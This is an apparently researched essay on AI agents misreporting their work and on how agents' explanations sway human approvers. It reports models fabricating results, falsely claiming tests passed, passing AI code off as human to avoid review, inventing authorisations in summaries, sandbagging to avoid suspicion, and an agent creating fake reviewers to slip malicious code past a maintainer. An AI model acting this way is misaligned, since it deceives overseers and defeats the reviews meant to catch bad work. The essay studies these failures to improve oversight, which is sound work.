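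The forecast is also about chat. In a similar simulation of coding work by OpenAI's staff, the newer model took level 3 actions more often than its predecessor, though still rarely. OpenAI reports instances of cheating and fabricated research results, and it advises users to supervise the model on long coding tasks. It suspects greater persistence is partly to blame, because the problem can get worse when the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's request, stresses persistence.

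Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of one model, gives five examples of Mythos 5 falling short of human researchers. In four of them, the problem was what the model told people. It called a production release healthy without sufficient verification, said it had tested work end to end when it had not, and announced a security problem based on a test it never ran. It also tried to present its code as a human's to avoid a second review.

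That attempt is directly relevant to dual control because it suggests that the review requirement depended on who had written the code. If a system relies on the agent to say who wrote the code, the agent can choose how much scrutiny it gets, even if the reviewers are excellent. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), a commentary on the card, reports that Anthropic's account draws on 886 internal sessions. Among the recurring faults, it lists skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort.

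Anthropic seems to have improved greatly on one of its own tests. Digital Applied (2026), a commercial site that summarised the card, gives a rate of 4.6% for dishonest summaries of code, compared with 65.2% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.6. Even if the site's figures are right, the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of report, such as the file reviews in OverclaimBench. A new release can also be worse in some respects. In September 2026 Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, because it more often followed certain system prompts that asked it to assert things it knew were false.

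### Claims that pass from one agent to the next

Suppose an agent writes "integration tests pass" without running any, and a second agent repeats that line in its project summary for the approver. The second agent has not overclaimed under Smyth and colleagues' definition, because its trace contains a document that supports the claim. An approver who checks the summary against that trace will find no discrepancy. The first agent's trace shows that no tests were run, but the summary gives the approver no reason to check it.

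Greenblatt ran into something similar when several agents worked in parallel on improving a score. He asked another model to merge their approaches and describe how they differed. One of the approaches was blatant cheating. The model's summary included enough detail for a careful reader to work this out, but the model did not flag it, and Greenblatt spent time merging and tuning a result that was partly fake. When he asked about cheating, the model immediately confirmed it.

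In his experience, AI reviewers have the same weakness. Write-ups have convinced them that an agent achieved something it had not, occasionally even when he had told the reviewer to look for the kind of cheating involved. When agents start their own reviewers, they sometimes write instructions that produce a much less critical review. This resembles the primed double check in the hospital studies, but here the agent being checked also influences how hard the reviewer looks.

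An agent on a long job also passes claims to itself. A model's context holds a limited amount of text, so when space runs low, many harnesses have the model write a summary and then drop most of the history, a process called compaction. The agent that continues, called the successor, treats the summary as its own notes, and often no person reads it.

Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, tested whether such summaries contain false statements about permission. The tasks were synthetic, such as cleaning up customer records or publishing a report, and each had a ledger outside the model that recorded what the agent was allowed to do. After compaction, the successor received only the system prompt and the summary. In one run, Ben Mehta approved a rename at step 1 and withdrew his approval at step 3. In its summary, the agent wrote that he had approved the rename on one condition.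 The successor went ahead with the rename in two of four runs.

Such errors were rare. Two small open-weight models each wrote more than a thousand summaries, and two AI readers confirmed a false authorisation in 0.1% of one model's summaries and 1.3% of the other's. These are minimums, because the readers saw only summaries that a simple rule had flagged. Many of the false authorisations followed a withdrawn approval, like Mehta's, and others followed a remark from someone with no authority to approve anything.

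Chu tested whether the false sentences mattered by restoring each task to the moment of compaction and rerunning the successor with neutral filler in their place. Unauthorised actions fell from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. In a later set they fell less, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs. Chu decided to pool the 120 runs after seeing results, so the size of the effect is uncertain, though its direction is as expected. Adding the true permissions to the summary only partly overrode a false approval that Chu had planted.

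The opposite error was more common. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of summaries contained an invented restriction, such as a need for approval where the ledger required none. The planned test found no significant effect on the successor from these restrictions, but they could still waste an approver's attention. A vague line in the system prompt, "Some actions need approval," was part of the cause. Replacing it with one specifying where requirements come from cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks.

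A false authorisation can do more damage than a false status claim, because the successor may never ask the approver. The harness can prevent this by storing the approvals itself and checking each tool call against them, whatever the summary contains. Larger models can also write bad handoffs. OpenAI has described summaries written during training in which a model told its successor to hide failures and invent missing data. According to Chu, OpenAI flagged such instructions in 2.15% of one model's summaries and 0.27% of another's, and said that better grading lowered the rate in later training.

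### An agent that supplied its own second reviewer

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran a cybersecurity exercise in which an agent tried to get malicious code into a real public software project. A volunteer maintainer had to approve the change. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* reports that the agent researched the maintainers and created several false identities. One claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing malicious, and another thanked the first for its independent review. When somebody publicly questioned the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused it.

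Bank examiners knew a simpler version of this problem, in which an employee with two user IDs could verify her own payment. The agent similarly wrote both the proposal and the apparently independent check, using reviewers it had invented. An approver who counted endorsements would have seen more support for this change than for many honest ones. The maintainer rejected it because of the code itself, which the invented reviewers could not change.

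The test conditions were far from ordinary use. According to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safety filters to measure their full capabilities. Some prompts were misconfigured, and in some runs the agent concluded that the task had no solution within its limits. But agents also exceeded their limits when the task was set up correctly. AISI counted 19 actions outside the intended scope, in 10 of 122 runs across seven models. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

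AISI had no purpose-built live monitoring. It noticed the incident because its general monitoring picked up unusual network traffic, and it found no evidence that anyone was harmed. GitHub, which hosted the project, confirmed that the activity broke its rules and removed what the agent had left behind, so this case has stronger outside confirmation than most.

Experts disagreed about the significance of the incident. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Scientific American, "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." She thought that talk of agents going rogue obscured the human decisions behind the test. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the safety research company Apollo Research, took the incident more seriously because agents from several developers keep choosing methods that their operators have not authorised. Both points seem right. Nobody told the agent to invent a reviewer,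 but it was working on an attack, and the case provides little evidence of how often an agent would do this while fixing an ordinary bug.

### Why training might produce false reports

Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts many tasks, a grader scores each attempt, and training makes the behaviour that scored well more likely. The grader may be a program, another model or a person. If the grader can see the report more easily than the work, the model may learn to write a good report rather than do the work well.

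A small calculation shows how this could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose an agent has done half a job. An accepted claim of completion scores 1, a false claim that the grader catches scores 0, and an honest admission scores *a*. If the grader catches a share *c* of false claims, a false claim scores 1 − *c* on average, and it pays better than an admission whenever

1 − *c* > *a*.

With *c* = 0.4 and *a* = 0.3, the false claim earns 0.6, twice as much as the admission. Raising *a* to 0.7 would make the admission earn more than the false claim, but finishing the job would then earn only 0.3 more than admitting it was half done. A better grader avoids this trade-off, but many tasks are hard to grade.

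Greenblatt thinks something like this is the main cause. He calls the resulting tendency "apparent-success-seeking", meaning that the model acts as if it aims to look successful, sometimes at the expense of the task. He doubts this is a deliberate plan and suspects a mix of habits that scored well in training. In his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, agents tended to skip the parts of a job that were difficult and not easy to check with a program, where a grader would be weakest. He almost never saw an agent volunteer that it might have done a job badly. This is one person's experience on unusually hard, long-running tasks, and the link to training is his inference.

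There is better evidence that graders can reward appearance. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studied a reward that checks medical answers against a list of criteria and adds a fixed amount to the score for each one met. It altered a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the score changed. Naming a specific item without analysing it raised the score considerably, while a paraphrase with the same meaning moved it by only about one point. This kind of reward gives a model little reason to do the harder reasoning. In Nolan's article, Aditya Singhal, an applied scientist at Amazon, similarly says that human graders favoured longer answers because they looked more thorough.

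In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether models learn to follow the grader. When the grader rewards what the developers intended, a model trying to please the grader behaves the same as one trying to follow the developers' intentions, so the researchers changed what the model believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and another copy on documents with these preferences reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the model could finish only by breaking an explicit promise of honesty.

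The models were checkpoints, or snapshots, from the training of OpenAI's o3. The table shows the share of runs in which each checkpoint broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards completion | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. Before it read any of the invented documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so by default it behaved much as it did when it believed that only completion counted.

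This is the strongest evidence for the training explanation, because the researchers changed the belief and observed the effect. But the checkpoints had received no safety training, so they are not the o3 that OpenAI released, and breaking a promise in a constructed dilemma differs from padding a status report. However, Højmark and colleagues count a monitor in deployment as a grader. If a model has learned to satisfy whoever judges its output, it may try to satisfy an approver too.

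Anthropic found that Mythos 5's awareness of being graded increased during training, though it was lower in deployment settings. In an earlier case that Højmark and colleagues cite, a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

#### Explanations that need no bad incentive

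An agent might lose track of its work. Greenblatt noticed that Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it ran out of context. Opus 4.6, which can hold five times as much text, left tasks badly incomplete much less often, and he attributes most of that improvement to the larger context. Context limits may explain much of the unfinished work, but they explain less convincingly why the agent doesn't mention it. In OverclaimBench, agents wrote misleading reports on sets of files that fitted inside the context of every proprietary model.

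An agent can also misread a tool's output or believe a false claim in another agent's notes. Some failures come from a lack of ability, and Greenblatt counts parts of the asynchronous conversion among them. Product changes can also cause failures. In April 2026 a director at the chip company AMD analysed nearly 7,000 Claude Code sessions and concluded that the tool had become lazy. According to Nolan, Anthropic blamed several programming issues, including an attempt to make the model more concise.

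If confusion alone explained false reports, agents should sometimes report gaps in work they had in fact finished. Wang and colleagues found false claims of success but no false admissions of this kind. Their sample was small, but the result, together with Greenblatt's observation that agents hardly ever express doubt about their work, suggests that confusion is not the only cause. The wording of the request also matters, since Guo and colleagues sharply reduced unreported failures by dropping a fixed answer format. Most likely, agents leave work unfinished for many reasons, and training makes them less likely to say so.

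### Rewarding the self-report separately

If an admission lowers the score for the task, one remedy is to score the admission separately. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment that did this with a version of GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a separate confession, in which it lists the instructions it should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

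A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the main answer. This removes the trade-off between *a* and 1 − *c* in the calculation above. The model can receive whatever reward a false claim earns in the main answer, plus a further reward for admitting that the claim was false.

In one example, a user wanted a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote a number after each sentence as if it had counted the words, but the numbers were wrong. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement.

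OpenAI tested the method on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4% of all cases. The share of violations it failed to confess therefore depends on how many answers broke an instruction. If half did, the model failed to confess about 9% of its violations, and about 8% of the confessions that reported no violation were wrong. If a fifth did, those figures would be about 22% and 5%. The estimates for wrong confessions assume that the model never confessed to something it had not done. The tasks are too different from those in OverclaimBench to measure an improvement, but a confession rate around 90% would make a clean report useful to an approver.

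In a further experiment, OpenAI deliberately used a weak judge to score both the model's answers and its confessions. The model learned to exploit the judge in its answers, so its accuracy appeared to rise but fell according to a stronger judge. Over the same training, its confessions became more accurate, and it eventually admitted nearly all of its violations. OpenAI's explanation is that telling the truth is usually easier than inventing an account that will convince a judge. The result is encouraging because real graders are often weak.

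Anthropic tested a range of honesty techniques in 2025 and got the best results from training on general examples of not deceiving people and from prompts that encourage honesty. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an adapter to report honestly. The adapter is a small set of extra weights that stays switched off while the main model works. Training it leaves the main model's weights unchanged, so it cannot make the model worse at its job. Training a model to confess carries that risk because it changes the weights that the model uses for its work. But training the adapter also cannot make the main model's ordinary reports more honest, so an approver would have to switch the adapter on and ask the model for a report.

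An approver could already use an admitted violation as a reason to look closer, but relying on a confession that reports no violations is riskier. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept, trained at small scale, and most of the missed violations occurred when the model was confused or had not noticed its mistake. An agent that wrongly believes its backup worked will honestly report no problem. If several agents relied on the same false note, they could all make the same mistake in their confessions.

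When an agent needs approval, its answer also has consequences. Greenblatt found that when he asked an agent whether it had completed the full instructions, it typically said at once that it had not. But when the harness let the agent stop only after printing a statement that it had worked through a checklist, it sometimes printed the statement without having done so. These are anecdotes about models that had no reported confession training, but an approval form is more like the checklist than the casual question, because the agent needs to give a particular answer to proceed. OpenAI's method relies on never penalizing the model for a confession during training. An approver who rejects work because of a confession does penalize it, and if a developer later trains on which work users accepted, admitting a fault will again reduce the model's reward.

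## How explanations change what people accept

An approver usually reads an account that favours the work, so the protection her approval provides depends partly on how such an account affects her judgement. Most of the relevant experiments study a similar but simpler situation. A person has a question to answer, an AI system recommends an answer, and the researchers vary whether an explanation comes with it.

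Overreliance is accepting an AI system's output when it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting it when it is right. A person relies appropriately when she does neither. Relying less is not the same as relying appropriately, since someone who rejects all output never overrelies but gets no benefit from the system.

An average can hide a rise in overreliance. Suppose an AI system makes 100 recommendations, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and people decide whether to accept them with and without explanations.

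| | No explanation | Explanation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right recommendations accepted (of 80) | 60 | 72 |
| Wrong recommendations accepted (of 20) | 8 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 72 | 80 |
| Wrong share of everything accepted | 11.8% | 14.3% |

With these explanations, people accepted 50% more wrong recommendations, and a larger share of what they accepted was wrong. A study that reported only correct decisions would miss this, and the explanations would look like a success. Approvals are meant to stop bad actions, so an experiment is informative about them only if it reports the first two rows separately.

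### An experiment with medical students

Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, did report them separately. They recruited 257 medical students in their fourth to sixth years at a large teaching hospital in China. Each student answered 15 cases with five possible answers each, giving 3,855 decisions in total. The cases came from a bank of 817 used in Chinese medical education and examinations. ChatGPT-4o answered 73.4% of the full bank correctly, while the students averaged 61.7% on a preliminary test, so they stood to gain from its advice.

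For each case, the student first divided 100 percentage points among the five answers by how likely she thought each was. She then saw the AI's advice and divided the points again. A random draw determined whether the advice was a single answer or a set of probabilities, and whether it came with a written explanation, such as a list of the symptoms that supported the diagnosis. Students earned more for accurate answers, which also increased a donation to patients.

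"Accuracy" in the results is the share of points that students put on the right answer after seeing the advice.

| | No explanation | Explanation | Change (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right | 87.4% | 93.7% | +6.3 points (4.9 to 7.7) |
| AI wrong | 14.3% | 9.4% | −4.9 points (−8.0 to −1.8) |

Because the AI was right in 73% of cases, explanations raised accuracy by 3.3 points overall.

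Some sources give smaller figures for the same experiment. The abstract of an undated working paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6. That abstract had appeared by September 2025, when a Chinese university used it in a seminar notice, SWUFE's *AI Transparency Paradox* (2025). The version with a gain of 6.3 and a loss of 4.9 dates from December 2025, and one of the researchers used those figures again for a talk in April 2026, according to BNBU's *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2026). The later figures are the ones to use, because the working paper's own results table already contained them.

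Most of the damage came from the wrong advice itself. Students who initially favoured the right answer and then received wrong advice started with about 80% of their points on the right answer. They ended with 35.7% on it if the advice came without an explanation, and 21.3% if it came with one. The advice alone therefore lowered that share by about 44 percentage points, and the explanation lowered it by a further 14. If approvers respond similarly, removing the rationale from an approval screen would help, but the proposal itself would still sway them.

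These students had also written down their own answer before they saw the AI's, as an independent double check requires. This did not protect them, perhaps because they were invited to revise their answer right away instead of stopping to find the cause of a mismatch.

Explanations helped most when the student was wrong and the AI was right. In those cases, 88.4% of students who saw an explanation ended on the right answer, compared with 74.6% of those who got the same advice without one.

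The evidence that the form of the advice mattered is weaker than Khanna and colleagues suggest. When the AI was wrong, the harm from explanations was 3.1 points if it had named a single answer, which was not statistically significant, and 6.6 points if it had given probabilities. They conclude that probabilities made the harm worse, but the two estimates have standard errors of 2.1 and 2.4 points, so the 3.5-point difference has a standard error of about 3.2 and could easily be chance. An agent asking for approval typically proposes one action, which is closer to the single answer, and the evidence of harm is weaker for that format.

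Whether the explanations helped overall also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Weighted by how often the AI was right or wrong, the explanations added 0.73 × 6.3 ≈ 4.6 points of accuracy when its advice was right and removed 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 1.3 points when it was wrong. They do net harm if a point lost matters more than about 3.5 times as much as a point gained. For a small edit that anyone can undo, the two kinds of mistake may be about equally harmful, but wrongly approving the deletion of a database could do hundreds of times as much harm as wrongly delaying it.

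### Sources and visible contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied which features of an answer lead people to rely on it. They first watched 16 people think aloud while answering questions with ChatGPT. The participants treated contradictions within an explanation as a sign that the answer was unreliable, and looked for sources to verify the details.

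In a follow-up controlled experiment, 308 participants answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses in advance with ChatGPT and Perplexity AI. Each response was either right or wrong, and came with or without an explanation and with or without clickable sources. Every participant saw a mixture.

Explanations made participants rely more on both right and wrong answers. Sources increased reliance on right answers by less than explanations did, but they reduced reliance on wrong ones. Participants relied on wrong answers less when an explanation contradicted itself than when it was consistent or when there was no explanation.

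The result for contradictions is less secure than the other two, because the contradictions occurred naturally in the responses instead of being assigned at random. Explanations that contradict themselves may also differ in other ways, such as being about harder questions. And if a model writes a consistent explanation for a wrong answer, there is no contradiction to notice. An approver therefore has little reason to trust an explanation just because it is consistent, though a contradiction is still a reason to distrust it.

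Sources seem more promising because they give the reader something outside the text to look at. An agent could point to a line in a log or a file that the approver can open. However, Kim and colleagues cite an earlier study in which participants rarely clicked on source links. A link that nobody opens may only make the answer look better supported. Whether people open it probably depends on how much work the check takes.

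Explanations and sources also made participants more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question. For an approver, the equivalent might be opening the trace or asking the agent what it left out. If agents' accounts have the same effect, approvers will accept more bad work and gather less evidence.

### Persuasive reasons for wrong advice

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues) tested explanations in a real selection process. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions while screening 48 submissions to a competition for social projects run through MIT Solve. According to the D^3 Institute at Harvard, 72 were experts and 156 were community screeners. Some evaluators worked alone, some saw an AI recommendation without reasons, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

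Evaluators followed the AI more often when it gave a rationale, but they made no better decisions than evaluators who saw only the recommendation. The study's 2025 conference paper reported that both groups did better than people working without AI. However, Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the study's 2026 text as finding that recommendations alone improved decision quality and narrative explanations did not.

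The added compliance was particularly strong when the AI recommended rejection. According to Wright, evaluators given rationales rejected substantially more submissions that an independent panel of experts would have advanced. The researchers attribute this to rationales suppressing "productive overrides", in which a person notices a bad recommendation and goes against it. A rejection counts as wrong here if the experts disagreed with it, though the project might still have failed.

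This result applies only indirectly to approvals, because the rationales in this study had their strongest effect when they argued for rejecting something, while an agent argues for approving its own proposal. Perhaps screeners with many submissions to read welcome a reason to reject one and move on. At an approval prompt, the quickest way to move on is usually to approve, so the same tendency would favour the agent, though the experiment did not test this.

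A rationale can also mislead when everything in it is true. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), 85 doctors and medical students each examined 80 chest X-rays with advice from an AI system. The advice came with a text explanation, a visual one, both or neither. Text explanations led participants to rely too much on the AI. When its conclusion was wrong, an explanation with correct content misled them into agreeing with that conclusion. Checking each statement in the explanation would not have revealed the mistake. Agents' accounts can also be accurate but misleading, like the report of an "additive approach" that Greenblatt received.

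The explanations in these experiments were mostly a model's ordinary attempts to justify its answer. *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration* (Teng, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations containing plausible misinformation in a randomised trial with 111 novice medical students. Misleading explanations significantly reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it compared with no explanation. The students' confidence did not reliably distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones.

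A trial of that size could miss a modest benefit, so its result doesn't contradict the 6.3-point gain that Khanna and colleagues found in a larger experiment. The result is still relevant to an agent that has learned to look successful, because its account of bad work may be more misleading than an honest attempt to justify a wrong answer.

### Why people accept a wrong explanation

#### Fluency

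One possible reason, suggested by Kim and colleagues, is that readers often don't engage closely with an explanation and rely on shortcuts such as fluency or superficial signs of expertise. These shortcuts are somewhat useful for judging explanations written by people, because someone who doesn't understand a subject often explains it badly. But a language model can write fluently whether its answer is right or wrong. Lane and colleagues similarly found that evaluators agreed with the AI more when its narrative was persuasive and consistent across the criteria.

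AI approvers may have the same weakness. *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used language models as judges in five tasks and gave them explanations of another model's forecasts. In four tasks, the explanations did not significantly improve accuracy. In one of those four, a placebo explanation showed that the judges became more confident because of the presence of a text, regardless of its content. In the fifth task, accuracy fell from 30% to 15% when the judges received the explanation, which is consistent with a coherent text hiding the forecasting model's failure. Replacing a hurried human approver with a model would therefore not remove the problem if the model reads the same account.

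Charts can mislead people as well as prose. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people chose an answer, saw the AI's suggestion and could switch. People without experience of AI switched to a wrong suggestion most often when the explanation was text (73.3% of the time), while those with experience did so most often when it was a bar chart (59.0%). Fluent writing can't explain the effect of a bar chart, but a chart, like fluent writing, may suggest that somebody has done careful work.

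#### Responsibility

People may also examine a recommendation less closely if they feel that the system shares responsibility for the outcome. *Unveiling the hidden layer* (Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues, 2026) studied this in an online price-estimation experiment with 200 people. An AI system advised all the participants, but only some saw which features of the item had led to its recommendation.

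The researchers looked at "negative consultations", in which a person drops a right answer for the AI's wrong one, and "positive consultations", in which a person drops a wrong answer for the AI's right one. Participants who found the system more transparent made fewer negative consultations. But they also trusted the system's competence more and attributed more responsibility to it, and both attitudes were associated with more negative consultations. The study found no comparable effects on positive consultations.

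Only the explanation was assigned at random. Participants reported their own trust and sense of responsibility, so something else could have influenced both those reports and their decisions. Responsibility could plausibly shift in approvals too, as it could in hospital double checks. But an approver's name is on the decision, and she may feel more responsible for a deleted database than a participant does for a misjudged price.

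#### Equal persuasiveness

The model proposed by Khanna and colleagues shows how an explanation could harm even a careful reader. Suppose a student thinks there is a 20% chance that diagnosis B is right. An AI that is right 73% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other four options, recommends B. It would do so 73% of the time if B were right and 6.75% of the time if B were wrong, a ratio of about 10.8. Bayes' rule multiplies the student's odds of 0.25 by 10.8, giving 2.7, a probability of 73%.

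Now the AI adds a good explanation, and the student counts it as further evidence. In the model, she multiplies her odds by exp(*λq*), where *q* is the perceived quality of the explanation and *λ* is how strongly quality sways her. If this factor is 2, her odds become 5.4 and her probability 84%. That would be reasonable if explanations of this quality were twice as common for right diagnoses as for wrong ones. If they are equally common, the correct factor is 1, and she should have stayed at 73%. The correct factor is the same likelihood ratio that measures how much an approver can learn from a clean report.

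The model's assumption that explanations are equally good whether the AI is right or wrong roughly fits the data, but the data do not establish it. Khanna and colleagues used each student's change of mind to calculate how accurate the student would have to believe the AI was. Explanations raised this implied accuracy from 83.9% to 88.2% when the AI was right and from 75.8% to 79.2% when it was wrong. Students therefore gave right advice more weight than wrong advice with or without an explanation, which suggests that they could still tell the two apart to some extent. Measured by the total change in a student's beliefs, however, explanations increased the response to wrong advice more than the response to right advice.

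The study's abstract also gives a figure of 15.2 points for how much students overestimated the explained AI's accuracy, but this covers only cases where the AI was right. Students who saw no explanation already overestimated it by 10.9 points in those cases, so the explanation added only 4.3 points.

Explanations from people may work differently. Khanna and colleagues cite research in which people gave each other financial advice. Explanations helped accurate information spread, mainly because right answers came with richer explanations than wrong ones. They believe this advantage disappeared in their own experiment because AI explanations of right and wrong answers were similarly rich. An approver who has learned from colleagues that a detailed justification is a good sign may be relying on a rule that doesn't work for AI agents.

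### Evidence that explanations can help

Some readers resist wrong explanations better than others. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested AI assistance with diagnosing skin conditions. Explanations from a language model made lay users more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, but experienced primary-care doctors benefited either way. Lead author Orson Xu says in MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the people who could gain most from AI are often "the ones most likely to be led astray by it".

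Even the medical students who already had the right answer were vulnerable, so knowing the answer to one case may protect people less than years of practice do. People who approve agents' work can be experts or novices. An engineer may know exactly what a command does, whereas an office manager who asks an agent to reorganise a database is closer to a lay user.

Xu and colleagues also found that when the AI was wrong, both groups did worse if they saw its suggestion first, so expertise did not protect the doctors from priming. Approval prompts almost always show the agent's proposal first.

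The effect of a rationale also depends on the type of judgement. In *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, an earlier analysis of the MIT Solve experiment, rationales made evaluators 12 percentage points more likely to follow the AI on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones. Presumably evaluators could check an objective criterion against the submission but had no similar way to check a judgement of quality. By analogy, an agent's rationale would have more influence on whether an approver believes a deletion is "safe" than on whether they believe a backup file exists.

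In an experiment by Cohen, Kraus and colleagues, people caught the AI's mistake 16.2% of the time after reading a fluent explanation, and 37.5% of the time when they saw only the model's estimate of how likely it was to be right. According to SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026), the first version of the paper called this a "Persuasion Paradox". A revision in August 2026 weakened the finding. It kept the percentages but reported that the differences among the four kinds of support were not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055), and concluded that no single strategy works everywhere.

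A result at p = 0.055 does not show that the difference is zero. The medical-student data also suggest that people are more likely to disagree with the AI when they see a probability without an explanation. When the AI was wrong and gave no explanation, students who saw probabilities put 18.2% on the right answer, compared with 10.4% for those who saw a single answer. But when the AI was right, students who saw probabilities were less accurate, at 85.7% compared with 89.0%.

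#### Stakes and repetition

Participants in an experiment may accept bad advice because little depends on it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) varied the stakes in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, which covers five experiments and 3,132 people. They chose difficult questions on which the AI's advice was wrong, and always let participants decline to answer. Participants with access to the AI almost never declined. They were right about a third as often as people without it, yet nearly twice as confident.

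Rewarding right answers and penalising wrong ones made participants seek and follow the advice less. They also declined to answer more often, though still far less than people without AI. Higher stakes should therefore make approvers more careful but not solve the problem. The experiments varied access to advice and did not test explanations. They also cannot show how often AI help is useful, because the advice was always wrong. But approvers need to be willing to say when they cannot tell whether an action is safe, and these results raise the question of whether an AI's justification makes them less willing.

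A related objection is that experiments inflate overreliance by asking for many similar decisions in a row. Matschak and colleagues give reasons to expect this. Repeated use of a system builds trust, and people put in less effort when each decision matters little and they get little feedback. Participants in the X-ray study each looked at 80 images, and a doctor with one worrying image might read the explanation more critically than they did.

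But the medical students saw only 15 cases each, and the MIT Solve evaluators made about 13 decisions each on average. The effect therefore does not need a very long series of decisions, although these studies did not vary the number. The objection also has less force when approvals are repetitive. A developer who answers dozens of prompts from a coding agent in a day is in much the same position as a participant in a long experiment, unlike a bank officer who approves one unusual payment a month.

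### From advice to approval

None of these experiments varied an agent's justification at an approval prompt while keeping the proposed action and the rest of the screen the same. Participants mostly received advice on a question, and they did not authorise an agent to act. Matschak and colleagues distinguish between a person who combines AI advice with her own knowledge to reach a judgement and one who supervises a system and steps in when it fails. Their study concerns the first role, and approvals belong mainly to the second.

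The closest case is *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), in which participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default. When explanations showed that the AI penalised non-White or female borrowers, participants were more likely to override its profit-maximising recommendation. An explanation can therefore help people reject advice if it includes a fact that counts against the advice. An agent's rationale would help in this way only if the agent included such facts, and agents that had left work unfinished usually omitted them.

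Chan also found that when participants' bonuses depended on repayment, they sought the predictions but avoided the explanations. He interprets this as wilful ignorance. An approver who wants the job finished by the end of the day has a similar reason not to look for problems.

Approvers may also know less than the participants did. The medical students had the facts of the case and could have reached the right answer unaided, but an approval screen may leave out the relevant files. The agent's account could therefore influence approvers more than the explanations influenced participants in the experiments.

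An explanation could be more useful to an approver than to a student in these experiments. The student can understand "the AI recommends B" without one, but the approver may face a long command that she cannot read, and may approve it because she doesn't know what else to do. An accurate, plain description of what the command does could help her refuse a bad one. The experiments provide little evidence about this, since their advice was intelligible without the explanation.

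The balance may be worse for approvals. If approvers already let through nearly all good actions, an explanation can hardly raise that share, but it can still lead them to approve more bad ones. Suppose 5% of proposals are bad, and adding a rationale raises the approval rate from 95% to 98% for good actions and from 40% to 50% for bad ones. The bad share of approved actions then rises from about 2.2% to 2.6%. In general, it rises whenever the rationale increases approvals of bad actions by a larger proportion than approvals of good ones. The medical students showed a similar pattern: among those who already had the right answer, explanations added 0.6 points when the AI was right and took away 14.4 when it was wrong.

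A direct test would show approvers the same pending actions with no rationale, with the agent's rationale, or with a neutral description of each action's effects. It would have to include bad actions and report approvals of good and bad ones separately. Detecting a rise from 40% to 50% in approvals of bad actions would take nearly 400 decisions on bad actions in each group, even if every decision were independent. If only 5% of the actions were bad, as they might be in ordinary use, each group would need nearly 8,000 decisions in total. Researchers can reduce that number by making bad actions much more common, but approvers who often see bad actions may become more alert than people who rarely do.

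## Accounts that are cheap to check

An approver can avoid being misled by an agent's account by working only from the trace, but the agent knows where the evidence is and the approver usually doesn't. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 real coding sessions, each cut off just before the user objected to something. The part before the objection averaged about 54,000 tokens (word fragments), roughly the length of a short novel, and the longest was about 327,000. An approver with only the trace has to search all of that for the one command that matters, which the agent could have pointed to in a line.

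### A plausible report and a checkable one

This defence covers only accounts that point to something. In one session that Yang and colleagues studied, an agent ran Biome, a program that checks code for errors and formatting faults. The agent filtered the output for lines containing the word "Checked", which left a single line, and reported "All clean." A later run found a formatting error. The remaining line showed that Biome had run, but Biome can print the same line even when it finds faults.

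Here are two ways to report that run, the first close to what the agent wrote and the second invented for comparison:

- "I ran the linter on the whole project. All clean."
- "I ran Biome and kept only the output lines containing 'Checked' (command 41 in the trace). The output was 'Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied.' I have not looked at the lines that would list errors."

The first version is plausible, but it would read the same if the project were full of errors. The second is checkable, meaning someone can test its claims against evidence with much less effort than redoing the work. It may still be false, since an agent can invent an output, but the approver can open command 41 and compare. Here she doesn't need to, because the agent states in the last sentence that nobody yet knows whether the code is clean.

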